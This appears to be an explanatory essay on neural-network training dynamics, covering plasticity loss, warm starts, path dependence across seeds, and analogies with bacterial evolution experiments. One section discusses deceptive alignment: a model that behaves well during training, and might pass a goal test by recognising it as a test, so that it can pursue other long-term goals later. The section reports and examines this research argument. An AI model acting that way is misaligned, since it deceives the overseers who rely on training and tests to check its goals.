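Weights that keep growing could also make a network harder to change, because a step of fixed size changes a large weight proportionally less. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 by 1% and a weight of 1 by only 0.1%. In the ant experiment, the weights grew steadily under standard training, and a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, reduced the damage. With the same kind of penalty, networks trained on the paired ImageNet categories were still improving after 5,000 tasks. But weight decay can also remove old circuits, so its success fits either explanation. A penalty that pulls weights towards their starting values, rather than towards zero, is a more specific treatment. *FIRE* (2026) explains that the penalty is used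 because a network is most plastic when it is new. This penalty was one of the methods that didn't help Lee and colleagues' warm-started networks.

Another possible cause is loss of rank. Dohare and colleagues measure the rank of a layer's activity by counting how many of its strongest patterns it takes to exceed 99% of the total strength. If a layer of four units has patterns with strengths of 10, 5, 0.1 and 0.05, the first two make up 99.01% of the total, so the rank is 2 and the units nearly duplicate one another. Rank fell sharply as their networks lost plasticity. I doubt that low rank is harmful by itself, because the grokking networks that Mehendale and Chopra studied also came to depend on far fewer directions as they generalized. A low rank may suit the current task but leave the network with too few distinct patterns to learn the next one easily.

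The last candidate is saturation, which can affect hidden units or the network's final answers. A tanh unit flattens out at both ends. Its slope is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.01 at an input of 3, where very little gradient gets through. Ash and Adams point out that shrinking the weights moves such units back towards the steep part of the curve. Saturated units can't be the general explanation for the harm from warm starts, because it also occurs in ResNets with ReLU units, which don't flatten out for positive inputs. Saturated answers are a better fit, since Ash and Adams measured that a confident network gets almost no gradient from its old examples. But when they penalized confidence, warm-started networks still reached only 49% to 51% accuracy, against 53% to 56% for cold-started ones.

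The suddenness of the change in data may matter as much as any of these factors. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that existing experiments switch tasks suddenly, and finds that plasticity loss is less of a problem when the change is gradual.

### Pretraining that makes fine-tuning worse

Developers nearly always give language models a warm start by pretraining them on general text before fine-tuning them. This usually helps, but *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) described an exception called ossification. When the new dataset is large, pretraining can make a model perform worse than one trained on the new data from scratch.

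Ash and Adams found a similar crossover in image classifiers. They trained a ResNet on one dataset and then on varying amounts of another. The earlier training often helped when the new data were scarce, but with more new data, starting from random weights frequently did better. Shrinking the trained weights and adding noise before training on the new data did at least as well as the better of these two options, so the method worked without knowing where the crossover lay.

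Longer pretraining can also make fine-tuning worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) calls this catastrophic overtraining and shows it in pretrained models of several sizes and designs. Its theoretical analysis implies that the damage is worst when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from pretraining, and that regularization during fine-tuning may not prevent it.

The mechanism may be nearly the opposite of ossification, though the result sounds similar. The same paper finds that longer pretraining also makes models more sensitive to simple perturbations of their weights. A random perturbation contains nothing to learn, so the damage it does shows that the model's existing abilities have become fragile, not that the model has failed to adapt. During fine-tuning, an overtrained model may therefore lose too much of what it knew, rather than change too little as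 an ossified model would. Old circuits blocking new ones would not explain this fragility, and neither would inactive units.

Shrinking old weights also helps in language models. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) copies a small model's weights into a larger model, shrinks them and adds noise. The final loss was usually lowest when the copied weights were shrunk to 20% to 40% of their original size, and adding noise worked much better than filling the new weights with zeros. Shrinking the copied weights also lets the larger model's new weights contribute, so the result isn't direct evidence that the small model's circuits interfere.

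It is less clear whether large language models lose their ability to learn over many rounds of training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that small transformers do lose this ability, called plasticity, and cites experiments in which smaller networks lost it sooner. It also criticizes an evaluation of models with more than a billion parameters for using only eight tasks. Dohare and colleagues' image networks were often still improving after eight tasks, so a model that learns eight without difficulty might still fail after a few hundred.

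## Does the path through training change the finished network?

A warm-started network can end up less accurate than a cold-started one trained on the same data, so the route through training sometimes matters. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, call this path dependence, and define it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. (An inductive bias is whatever makes training favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well.) They describe two extremes:

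| | Maximum path dependence | Minimum path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Different runs | End differently, depending on which circuits each learned early | End nearly the same |
| Late training | Leaves the model's high-level properties roughly constant | Often changes them drastically |
| Early circuits | Never disappear outright, and still do the parts of the task they first solved | Often give way completely to new, more powerful circuits |
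| Predicting the result | Requires working through the order of learning | May only require comparing finished circuits, for example by size |

Hebbar and Hubinger stay mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth.

The survival of circuits is one of eight properties they group under path dependence. Others include how much finished models differ between random seeds, how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and how strongly early interventions affect the result. They suspect that all eight rise and fall together, but they don't prove this and accept that the properties could vary separately.

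A network can keep its early circuits without the outcome depending on its path through training. The linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved keeps every pattern it learns, yet different runs end with the same function. The outcome can also vary when the early circuits are gone. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained dropped their tables of pairs, but different seeds still led to different general solutions.

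### Could general machinery wipe out the rest?

Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether some kind of "general intelligence circuitry" might form late in training and replace much of the earlier circuitry, because it would handle more cases per parameter. A circuit for general reasoning might make hundreds of special-purpose circuits redundant, just as a rule for addition makes a lookup table of sums redundant. A property that had looked stable for most of training could then vanish near the end.

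Grokking is the closest known example of a general circuit displacing more specific ones, and Varma and colleagues explain it similarly, in terms of circuit efficiency. But handling more cases per parameter is an advantage only if something limits or penalizes the use of parameters, such as a small network or weight decay. Shortcuts also cover many cases with few parameters, so a general circuit wouldn't automatically displace them. General circuits may also depend on specific ones, as in the transformer that combined two facts by looking up each one. If general circuits do form late, they seem more likely to remove the circuits whose work they duplicate than to remove everything. This is an extrapolation, because none of these networks had anything like general intelligence.

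One respondent to Hebbar and Hubinger's post cites induction heads as evidence against path dependence, because they form at around the same point in training across model sizes and designs. The respondent adds that the timing seems very sensitive to how a model represents the positions of words. The similar timing shows that different runs pass through a common stage, but it doesn't show whether they finish with the same circuits or what happens to the circuits they had before.

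According to another reply, path dependence is a property of a particular training process, not of deep learning as a whole, so developers may be able to choose how much of it they get. Low path dependence is also harder to establish than high, according to the same reply. One clear difference between two runs shows that the path mattered, but to show that it didn't, researchers would have to establish that the two models behave the same on practically every input.

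### Traces of the starting weights

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, provide good evidence that path dependence varies with the training process. They multiplied a network's random starting weights by a scale between 0.1 and 2.5, trained it, and recorded its test accuracy. They call the result initialization memory:

memory = highest average accuracy at any scale − lowest average accuracy at any scale

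The main experiments used a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs for 300 epochs, with ten random seeds per setting. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 photographs, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. All these networks got at least 99.5% of their training photographs right.

Changing the optimizer, the learning rate or the penalty on large weights could remove most of this difference. The table gives initialization memory in percentage points of test accuracy:

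| Training method | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 0.01 with a penalty of 0.01 on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

With batches of 128, AdamW and Muon left differences of 4.7 and 4.0 points between starting scales. Adam did about as well without weight decay, so weight decay isn't the only thing that can reduce the effect of the starting scale. Training for longer at the low learning rate didn't help, and the difference was still about 26 points after 5,000 epochs of plain gradient descent. A standard, well-tuned recipe with momentum, weight decay, data augmentation and a learning rate of 0.1 reduced the difference to 0.0 points at 94.2% accuracy.

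Das and colleagues explain these results with a network of two weights, a and b, which multiplies its input by ab. To return the input unchanged, the network must learn weights whose product is 1. If gradient descent takes very small steps, a² − b² doesn't change during training. Starting from (2, 0), the weights end at about (2.06, 0.49). Starting from (0.1, 0), they end at about (1.00, 1.00). Both products are about 1, but the first pair remains far from equal because a started large.

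A penalty on large weights shrinks a² − b² towards zero, just as it shrank the difference between the weights in Musat's model of addition. Noise from small batches and Adam's rescaling of each step can also change it. Das and colleagues estimate how far each influence has progressed by adding up the learning rate η over all the steps taken:

- for the penalty, λ · Σ η, where λ is its strength
- for batch noise, (1/b) · Σ η², where b is now the batch size
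- for Adam, Σ η

Extra epochs had so little effect because squaring a small learning rate makes it much smaller. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, the total for batch noise is about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000. For the penalty, the difference was still 17.4 points at a total of 0.94 but less than one point at 4.7. These totals ignore the gradual fall in the learning rate, and Das and colleagues present the formulas as a way to organize their results, not as a theorem about ResNets.

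Step size may explain part of the effect. In a layer followed by batch normalization, making the weights 25 times larger leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. Relative to the size of the weights, each step of plain gradient descent is then 625 times smaller. Adam largely cancels the change in the gradient, so its relative steps are only about 25 times smaller. The networks with large starting weights may therefore have differed from the others in how fast their early layers could learn, as well as in where they started.

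Initialization memory also measures only accuracy, and networks in different basins can be equally accurate. A memory of zero means the scale of the starting weights no longer affects accuracy, but the circuits could still differ.

### The same features, stored differently

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared the internals of networks that grokked with those of networks that improved on training and test examples together, which they call steady learning. All the networks had the same data, design and regularization. Only the scale of the starting weights differed, with larger weights leading to grokking.

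One task was addition modulo 113. The networks learned the familiar sine and cosine waves both when they grokked and when they learned steadily. The average inverse participation ratio was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning. A neuron that mainly handles the sine and cosine of one frequency has a ratio near one half.

The other task was to classify 16 × 16 grids of up and down spins, taken from a simple physical model of a magnet, as ordered or disordered. Manning-Coe and colleagues chose training examples that favoured classifying a grid by its energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. On both routes, the activity of the final layer's neurons closely followed the energy.

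The networks differed in how many weights they needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues removed the smallest weights in each layer a few at a time and plotted accuracy against the fraction removed. If A is the area under that curve, their measure of compressibility is

c = 1 / (1 − A)

For example, if accuracy stays perfect until 80% of the weights are gone and then drops to zero, A is 0.8 and c is 5.

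In modular addition, the networks that grokked were all about equally compressible, regardless of the scale of their starting weights. Steady learners were more compressible when their starting weights were smaller. With ten times the usual weight decay, the researchers could remove 95% of a steady learner's weights for a 5% drop in accuracy, about five times the compression they achieved after grokking. But the inverse participation ratio also fell nearly tenfold, so the network no longer had clean waves and "the same features" is no longer a good description.

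The extra weights in the grokked networks could be left over from memorization. The experiment can't show this, because the large starting weights that caused the networks to memorize first could also have made the final solution less compact, and Manning-Coe and colleagues didn't look for the memorized table in the finished weights. The difference disappeared when they increased the batch size from 64 to 200, and they found no clear relation between starting scale and compressibility in the magnet task. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, adds handwritten digits as a third task and again reports the same features on both routes, with efficiency differing by up to a factor of ten.

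### Language models from different seeds

Researchers can also keep the training method fixed and change only the random seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this with 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training text.

Most runs of the same size reached similar accuracy. The two exceptions, both at 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in their training loss. But runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa,

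κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On two sets of science questions, kappa (agreement beyond chance) between runs with different random seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If each question has four choices and the models pick each one equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that all the models at first chose the same wrong answers, which would probably explain the early peak.

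They also compared each model's answers during training with its own final answers. Agreement was about 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then rose until the end. At step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, a model's answers predicted its own final answers about as well as another finished run's answers did, and they became the better predictor only later. Hebbar and Hubinger asked whether more consistency over time means less consistency between runs, and here both were moderate at the same stage.

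Poor runs were hard to predict. Van der Wal and colleagues could see in hindsight that the weight statistics of the two exceptional runs had departed from the usual pattern long before accuracy fell. But they needed at least the first 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final performance reliably.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each size from the same set of models. They compared the full probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

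D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that two models give to a token, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the models agree exactly, D is 0. If there are only two possible tokens and one model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives both 0.5, D is about 0.37. The average difference between seeds went through four phases:

| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models were doing |
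|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Starting to use context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, roughly level in the smallest | Forming induction heads near the start of this phase |

The models' predictions of the text improved almost continuously, even between steps 256 and 2,000, when they became less similar to one another. Different models presumably learned to use different parts of the context first. Later training partly undid these differences in the larger models, as one would expect under low path dependence, but the smallest models' predictions ended about as far apart as they had begun.

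The result also depended on the word. Predictions of common words and function words, such as "the", became similar across seeds, while predictions of rare words ended up further apart than at the start of training. The path through training can therefore affect only some of a model's predictions. The larger models had at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Comparisons of large-scale structure tend to find closer agreement. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models with three seeds and measured which layers resembled one another in each model. That pattern correlated at about 0.99 between seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also found very similar overall structure across seeds, with some differences it left unexplained. But models with the same overall structure can still differ in their individual circuits. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*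 (2026) warns that a circuit found in one model may not reappear when the model is retrained from another seed.

### Early checks of a model's goals

Path dependence matters for AI safety because researchers may find it easier to examine a model's goals early in training, while the model is still fairly simple. Their findings would apply to the finished model only if those goals last. Hebbar and Hubinger expect such checks to be more reliable under high path dependence. Under low path dependence, the model could reorganize late in training and make the early checks worthless.

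A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only as a means to some other goal, which it intends to pursue later. It would act just like an aligned model throughout training, so in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) asks which of the two gradient descent is more likely to find. He makes one argument for the case where the path through training changes the finished network and another for the case where it doesn't. He assumes that training is demanding enough that any successful model must fully understand what its trainers want.

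Under high path dependence, his argument follows the order of learning. A model first picks up proxies, meaning simple goals that usually go along with the intended one. In one experiment he describes, the coin in a video game was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin. Later the model comes to understand its own training. Hubinger considers three ways in which its performance could then improve:

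- Training could gradually make the proxies perfect.
- Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the trainers want.
- Training could turn the proxies into long-term goals, so that the model performs well now in order to pursue them later.

He thinks the third is the most likely, because it takes only a small change and improves performance at once.

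If path dependence is low, the order of learning doesn't matter, so Hubinger compares the finished models. An aligned model has to contain either a full description of the intended goal or an accurate pointer to it. He considers a deceptive model simpler because it can have any simple long-term goal and work out how to behave in training. The deceptive model also needs extra computation to work out that playing along serves its goal, which he counts in favour of the aligned models. Its advantage in simplicity may be smaller than he suggests, because it also has to locate the trainers' goal within its knowledge before it can act on that goal.

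Hubinger expected deceptive alignment by default whether path dependence is high or low, and he leaned slightly towards low. His evidence for low path dependence included grokking, in which networks eventually reach an exact algorithm whatever they were doing before. For high path dependence, he cited copies of BERT that generalized differently after the same fine-tuning. Both findings concern how networks solve tasks, and neither involves a model with long-term goals.

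Whether early goals last also depends on which of the three routes training takes. A pointer would make the old proxies useless, and Hubinger expects them to disappear. On the deceptive route they last, because any long-term goal would produce the same good behaviour in training. The loss then has no effect on which goal the model has. Only regularization can still change it, as with the difference between the two weights in Musat's model, so the goal might drift towards a simpler one.

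Even under high path dependence, checking a model's goals early in training could miss the change that matters most. Suppose researchers find that a half-trained agent wants coins only in the current game. If training later extends that goal to all future coins, the researchers will have correctly identified what the agent wants but not how far into the future it would want it. Hubinger still sees an advantage in checking early. A model that isn't yet deceptive has no reason to hide its goals, so researchers could correct its proxies before deception develops.

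The comparisons across starting weights and seeds didn't test any of this. They measured accuracy, next-token predictions, answers to questions and the structure of internal activity. Of the things van der Wal and colleagues measured, gender bias is the closest to a value. A strong preference for male words appeared between steps 100 and 1,000, when the models were starting to learn gender agreement. The bias scores varied a lot, but the researchers attribute this more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences between models. Models of this size are also unlikely to have long-term plans that training could preserve or remove.

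Researchers can test simple goals without waiting for such models. Hebbar and Hubinger describe an agent that ends up with the wrong proxy in half of all training runs, and ask whether pausing early would reveal which proxy it will have. With the coin game, researchers could train many agents from different seeds, save checkpoints, and test whether the agent at each checkpoint follows the coin when it is moved. If each run's early results predicted its final ones, at least this kind of goal would last. The test wouldn't settle what happens in a model that understands its training, because that model could recognize the moved coin as a test and follow it for that reason.

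## Does training accumulate layers as evolution does?

An agent that kept the first goal it learned would resemble an animal that keeps instincts from distant ancestors. Whether to expect this depends on why evolution preserves old structures and whether the same reasons apply to gradient descent.

Evolution modifies organisms that already work, rather than clearing away old structures and designing new ones. A mutation changes a small part of the genome at random and usually lasts only if its carriers survive and reproduce. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, quotes the biologist François Jacob, who in 1977 called organisms "a patchwork of odd sets pieced together".

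Gradient descent seems much better than evolution at removing leftover circuits, because it can change every weight at once to reduce one loss. The gradient pushes against an old circuit that raises the loss, and weight decay shrinks one that does nothing. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar point about behaviour. Dog breeders have to wait for a mutation that makes dogs less likely to attack strangers, whereas gradient descent adjusts each weight on each training example.

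But gradient descent is also local and sequential. Each step makes a small change to improve the weights that earlier steps produced, without comparing them with a network redesigned from scratch.

### Parts that other parts depend on

Old structures can survive because later ones depend on them. *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability* (Wimsatt and Schank, 2004) describes an organism as a network in which each gene or process is linked to whatever it affects. A part's generative entrenchment is how much of the network it affects, directly or indirectly. In the simplest models, the chance that changing a part is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of parts that depend on it. If a random change has an independent 95% chance of leaving each dependent part working, it has a 77% chance of leaving five such parts all working, but only an 8% chance with fifty.

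Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea in simulated gene networks. In an earlier model by Stuart Kauffman, every connection was equally valuable, and after 1,000 generations mutation had replaced about 45% of the good connections at random. In their version, connections with more dependents were more valuable. About half of the good connections still disappeared, but nearly all of those had few dependents.

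In some groups, including amphibians, early development varies more than the theory of entrenchment would suggest. Wimsatt and Schank note that duplicated, redundant or modular parts should be less entrenched, and that their models don't yet handle these properly. They also leave open how complex organisms can keep evolving, if not mainly by adding to what they have.

Gradient descent has a way around entrenchment that random mutation lacks, because it can change a part and its dependents together. *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* gives the example of two identical modules whose combined output becomes useless if they differ. A mutation would almost always change only one of them and break the network. A smooth version of this example has the loss

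(a + b − 2)² + 100(a − b)²

where a and b are the settings of the two modules. If both start at 0, the loss is 4. Raising a alone to 0.1 increases it to 4.61, but raising both to 0.1 reduces it to 3.24. The gradient is −4 for each, so gradient descent raises them equally until both reach 1 and the loss is zero.

The dependence between the modules still limits training. If the learning rate is above 0.005, any small mismatch between a and b grows instead of shrinking, so the steps have to be small. Evolution can also make some progress, since a mutation that raises a alone by less than about 0.04 lowers the loss. A part with many dependents may therefore improve more slowly under gradient descent without getting stuck. It gets stuck only if no small change helps, even when everything else changes with it.

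Entrenchment might explain why speech models kept traces of a lost language in their lowest layers, but those experiments didn't vary how much depended on the early features.

### What happens to unused abilities

The best evidence on unused abilities comes from a long-running experiment with *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations from one clone. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Glucose is the only food in the medium that the original bacteria could use. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later, as one can reload a training checkpoint.

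In this medium, the ability to live on other foods is useless. Blount reports that all twelve populations lost the ability to use ribose, a sugar, through similar deletions. Most other abilities lasted longer. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, measured how fast evolved strains grew on a range of foods. The table counts combinations of strain and food:

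| Generation | Strains | Faster than the ancestor | Slower than the ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | All | 165 | 99 |
| 50,000 | All | 119 | 167 |
| 50,000 | Normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | High mutation rate | 39 | 115 |

The strains with high mutation rates had defective DNA repair, which can make mutations about a hundred times as frequent. Since most of the losses by generation 50,000 were in these strains, Leiby and Marx conclude that unused abilities declined mainly because mutations accumulated, rather than because losing them was an advantage. Selection probably mattered more early in the experiment. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) describes most changes in that period as side effects of selection, which broadened some abilities and narrowed others.

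Defences can decay too. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* tested strains that had evolved without antibiotics, and found that they had become more sensitive ten times as often as they had become more resistant.

Mutation and weight decay both degrade unused structure, but mutation does so much less evenly. Leiby and Marx report 599 single-letter changes in coding regions after 40,000 generations in one population with a high mutation rate. If these fell at random on the bacterium's roughly 4,000 genes, they would miss about 86% of them. Weight decay shrinks every unused weight at every step. However, developers can turn weight decay off, and then there may be nothing to degrade a muted circuit, whereas mutation never stops. Training can therefore preserve unused structure either better or worse than evolution does.

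Some of the lost abilities were also recoverable. In 61 cases, a strain with a high mutation rate had completely lost the ability to grow on a particular food at the usual 37°C, but in 35 of these it could still grow at 30°C. The same was true of the other strains in 6 of 23 cases. Leiby and Marx suspect that mutations had made the proteins unstable at the higher temperature. Much of the machinery must still have been there, although someone testing only at 37°C would have concluded that it was gone.

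An unrewarded ability can also last because a rewarded one depends on it. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes computer programs that evolved while being rewarded for only one logical operation, EQU. Programs descended from two particular ancestors lost most other operations but always kept OR, and often performed it better as they improved at EQU. Similarly, the transformer that learned to combine two facts kept its earlier lookup of single facts, because the new method depended on it.

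### New uses for old parts

The bacteria's medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations began to use it. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) traced the new ability to an old gene.

The gene makes a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it is normally inactive when oxygen is present. A mutation duplicated a 2,933-letter stretch of DNA, which placed one copy of the gene under the control of a promoter (a DNA switch) that works in oxygen. Blount and colleagues also isolated 13 descendants of a citrate-using clone that could no longer use citrate, and all 13 had lost the duplication.

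The silent gene resembled a muted circuit that becomes useful again. Gradient descent also reuses old parts. One transformer kept its second layer when it switched from copying labels to recalling them. Pythia's reuse of its bigram weights may be another example, though the evidence is weaker.

After a gene is duplicated, one copy can keep its old function while the other changes. Ordinary training by gradient descent has no step that copies a block of weights elsewhere in the network, so the transformer that combined facts had to learn some of them a second time in its upper layers. Duplication also reduces entrenchment, so in this respect networks may be more constrained by their early structure than genomes are. A wide network can partly compensate by building a replacement from spare units.

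### Running evolution again

Citrate use might have appeared so late because it required an extremely rare mutation, or because earlier mutations had to make it possible. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. Bacteria from later generations should evolve citrate use more often if earlier mutations were needed, but no more often if one rare mutation was enough.

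Whether a clone produced citrate users depended on the generation it came from. In his dissertation, Blount reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Of the 270 clones the researchers tested altogether, only 13 produced citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later.

The 2012 study assigned most of these clones to branches of the population's family tree:

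| Branch | Clones tested | Clones that produced citrate users |
|---|---|---|
| Branch not seen after generation 15,000 | 16 | 0 |
| Branch 1 | 55 | 2 |
| Branch 2 | 97 | 2 |
| Branch 3, where citrate use first evolved | 37 | 8 |

Blount and colleagues infer at least two preparatory mutations, one before the last three branches separated and another in branch 3. They then gave cells many copies of the citrate gene with its new promoter. Cells from the ancestor and from branches 1 and 2 still grew poorly on citrate, so the new gene arrangement worked best with mutations that branch 3 already had.

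Part of the preparation involved acetate, a waste product that some of the bacteria had evolved to eat. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* explains that this adaptation apparently made access to citrate slightly beneficial, when it had previously been harmful. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) adds that the population also had to maintain its "adaptive potential" until competition subsided.

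Critics dispute how much this experiment shows about historical contingency, the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could have gone differently. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) argue that the absence of citrate users in the other populations only makes the evolution of citrate use look contingent. The replays are stronger evidence because they compare different starting points directly, but they don't show that citrate use would be as rare under conditions that favoured it more strongly.

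History matters only when changes interact. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that if each mutation had the same effect regardless of the others, later mutations wouldn't depend on earlier ones. The linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved is similar, because it learns each pattern independently. But in an induction circuit, one part receives almost no gradient until the others have started to form.

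The replays resemble the experiments in which Frankle and colleagues trained copies of a partly trained network. In both cases, copies with similar overall performance can differ in other ways. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical bacterial population improved its fitness by about 70% over 50,000 generations, while pairs of populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018), a review of many such experiments, found that populations differ more in their traits and genes than in their fitness. Language models trained from different seeds also reach similar accuracy but disagree on individual questions.

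Training differs from evolution in where useful changes come from. A bacterial population may have to wait thousands of generations for the right mutation to occur by chance. Gradient descent calculates a useful direction from the data at every step, which should make separate training runs more alike than separately evolving populations. Path dependence in training comes instead from the starting weights, the order of the data and other details of the training method.

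### Getting worse on the way

Every organism in a line of descent had to survive long enough to reproduce. Chance can spread a slightly harmful mutation, especially in a small population, but a lineage can't pass through a stage at which nothing survives.

A useful change that starts out weak has to survive until later changes strengthen it. When Blount and colleagues inserted a single copy of the new promoter next to the citrate gene, the bacteria took more than 60 hours after their glucose ran out to start growing on citrate. Researchers in the main experiment transferred the bacteria every 24 hours, which was too soon for this growth to begin. The modified bacteria still had a 1% advantage over otherwise identical ones. Later mutations added copies of the new arrangement, which made citrate use much more effective.

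A neural network doesn't have to survive between training steps, so developers can keep training one that performs badly, such as when a large learning rate temporarily raises the loss. They can even replace several layers with random weights and let the network relearn, though no animal could recover from comparable damage to its brain. Nikishin and colleagues did this with reinforcement-learning agents.

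That freedom matters less if developers don't use it. Gradient descent with small steps mostly lowers the loss, so it may not reach a better solution if the network would have to get worse first.

### From one loss to one goal

Training optimizes all of a network's parameters together against one loss, so some argue that it should produce unified goals. An early drive that conflicts with what training rewards would then lose its influence, while useful drives would come to serve a common goal. Any old drives that remained would be only minor habits.

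A system trained on a single measure can have more than one goal. Natural selection favours whatever increases reproductive success, yet it produced animals with hunger, fear and attachment to their young. Drives can coexist as long as they produce good results together. In a network, a drive can last because removing it would raise the loss, or because it is unused and nothing removes it.

Writers on AI disagree about how much we can learn about AI training from evolution. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the sudden surge in human capabilities is no reason to expect one in AI, because evolution and AI training have different structures. Evolution slowly changes the genes that build a brain, and almost everything the brain learns is lost when the animal dies, except what humans pass on through culture. AI training changes the learner's weights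 directly. A version of the post titled *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, all before evolution takes one step.

Pope also argues that people's failure to pursue reproductive success is no evidence about whether AI systems will share human values. He considers learning within a lifetime a much better comparison. If he is right, old human instincts aren't good evidence that networks keep early drives. But learning within a lifetime isn't evidence for unified goals either, because people acquire many conflicting aims that way.

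In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman favors the comparison that Pope rejects, likening gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to what a person learns in life. His reasons concern how slowly each process takes in information and how much it compresses that information, so they don't show that gradient descent also preserves old drives.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* draws a more reassuring conclusion from evolution. It argues that, to the extent that the analogy holds, AI systems should be more likely to do what training selected them for. This doesn't settle whether they do it through one goal or several.

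Yudkowsky and Soares see an important difference in how much information evolution and gradient descent can store. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes. They argue that genes for real friendliness were a compact way to make people seem friendly, and that gradient descent has less need for such a simple solution because it can store far more patterns.

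Their "wild guess" is that Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, was a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns that training had also made to work together. They thought 2025 models were somewhat less shallow. If the guess is right, joint optimization may coordinate many patterns without merging them into one.

*The Selfish Machine* describes Zador and LeCun's argument that AI systems needn't want power, because natural selection didn't produce them. Others call this false reassurance. Even if training doesn't preserve ancient animal drives, it could create new ones.

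### From circuits to motives

Results about arithmetic circuits are hard to apply to motives. In modular addition, the general rule can replace the memorised table because it gives the same training answers with smaller weights. Every pair of numbers also has a correct answer. But training rarely determines what an agent should want in every situation, and several goals may produce the same behaviour in all the situations training covers.

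An early drive may be more like a shortcut. Suppose an agent first learns to collect coins and later learns to win the game. If collecting coins usually helps it win, training puts little pressure on it to drop the drive. If collecting them sometimes makes it lose the game, the agent may learn to ignore coins only in those situations. So the drive could plausibly last, but Qiu and colleagues' formulas apply to classifiers, not to agents that plan.

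Evidence about grammar is even less direct evidence about motives. A language model can give the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to" a higher probability than the grammatical alternative without wanting anything. Even a circuit that represents a motive may only help the model predict what someone else will say, since, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, predicting what drunk people say doesn't require being drunk.

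Keeping old circuits also doesn't imply keeping old motives. An early circuit that recognizes coins could later help an agent avoid them, and an agent could keep wanting coins after training had replaced every circuit it first used to find them.

To show that an early motive survived, researchers would need to find a component that steers the agent's choices across many tasks, including some where this lowers the reward. Changing that component should change what the agent pursues, not just how well it performs. Researchers could then look for the same influence in earlier checkpoints, even if different circuits produced it.
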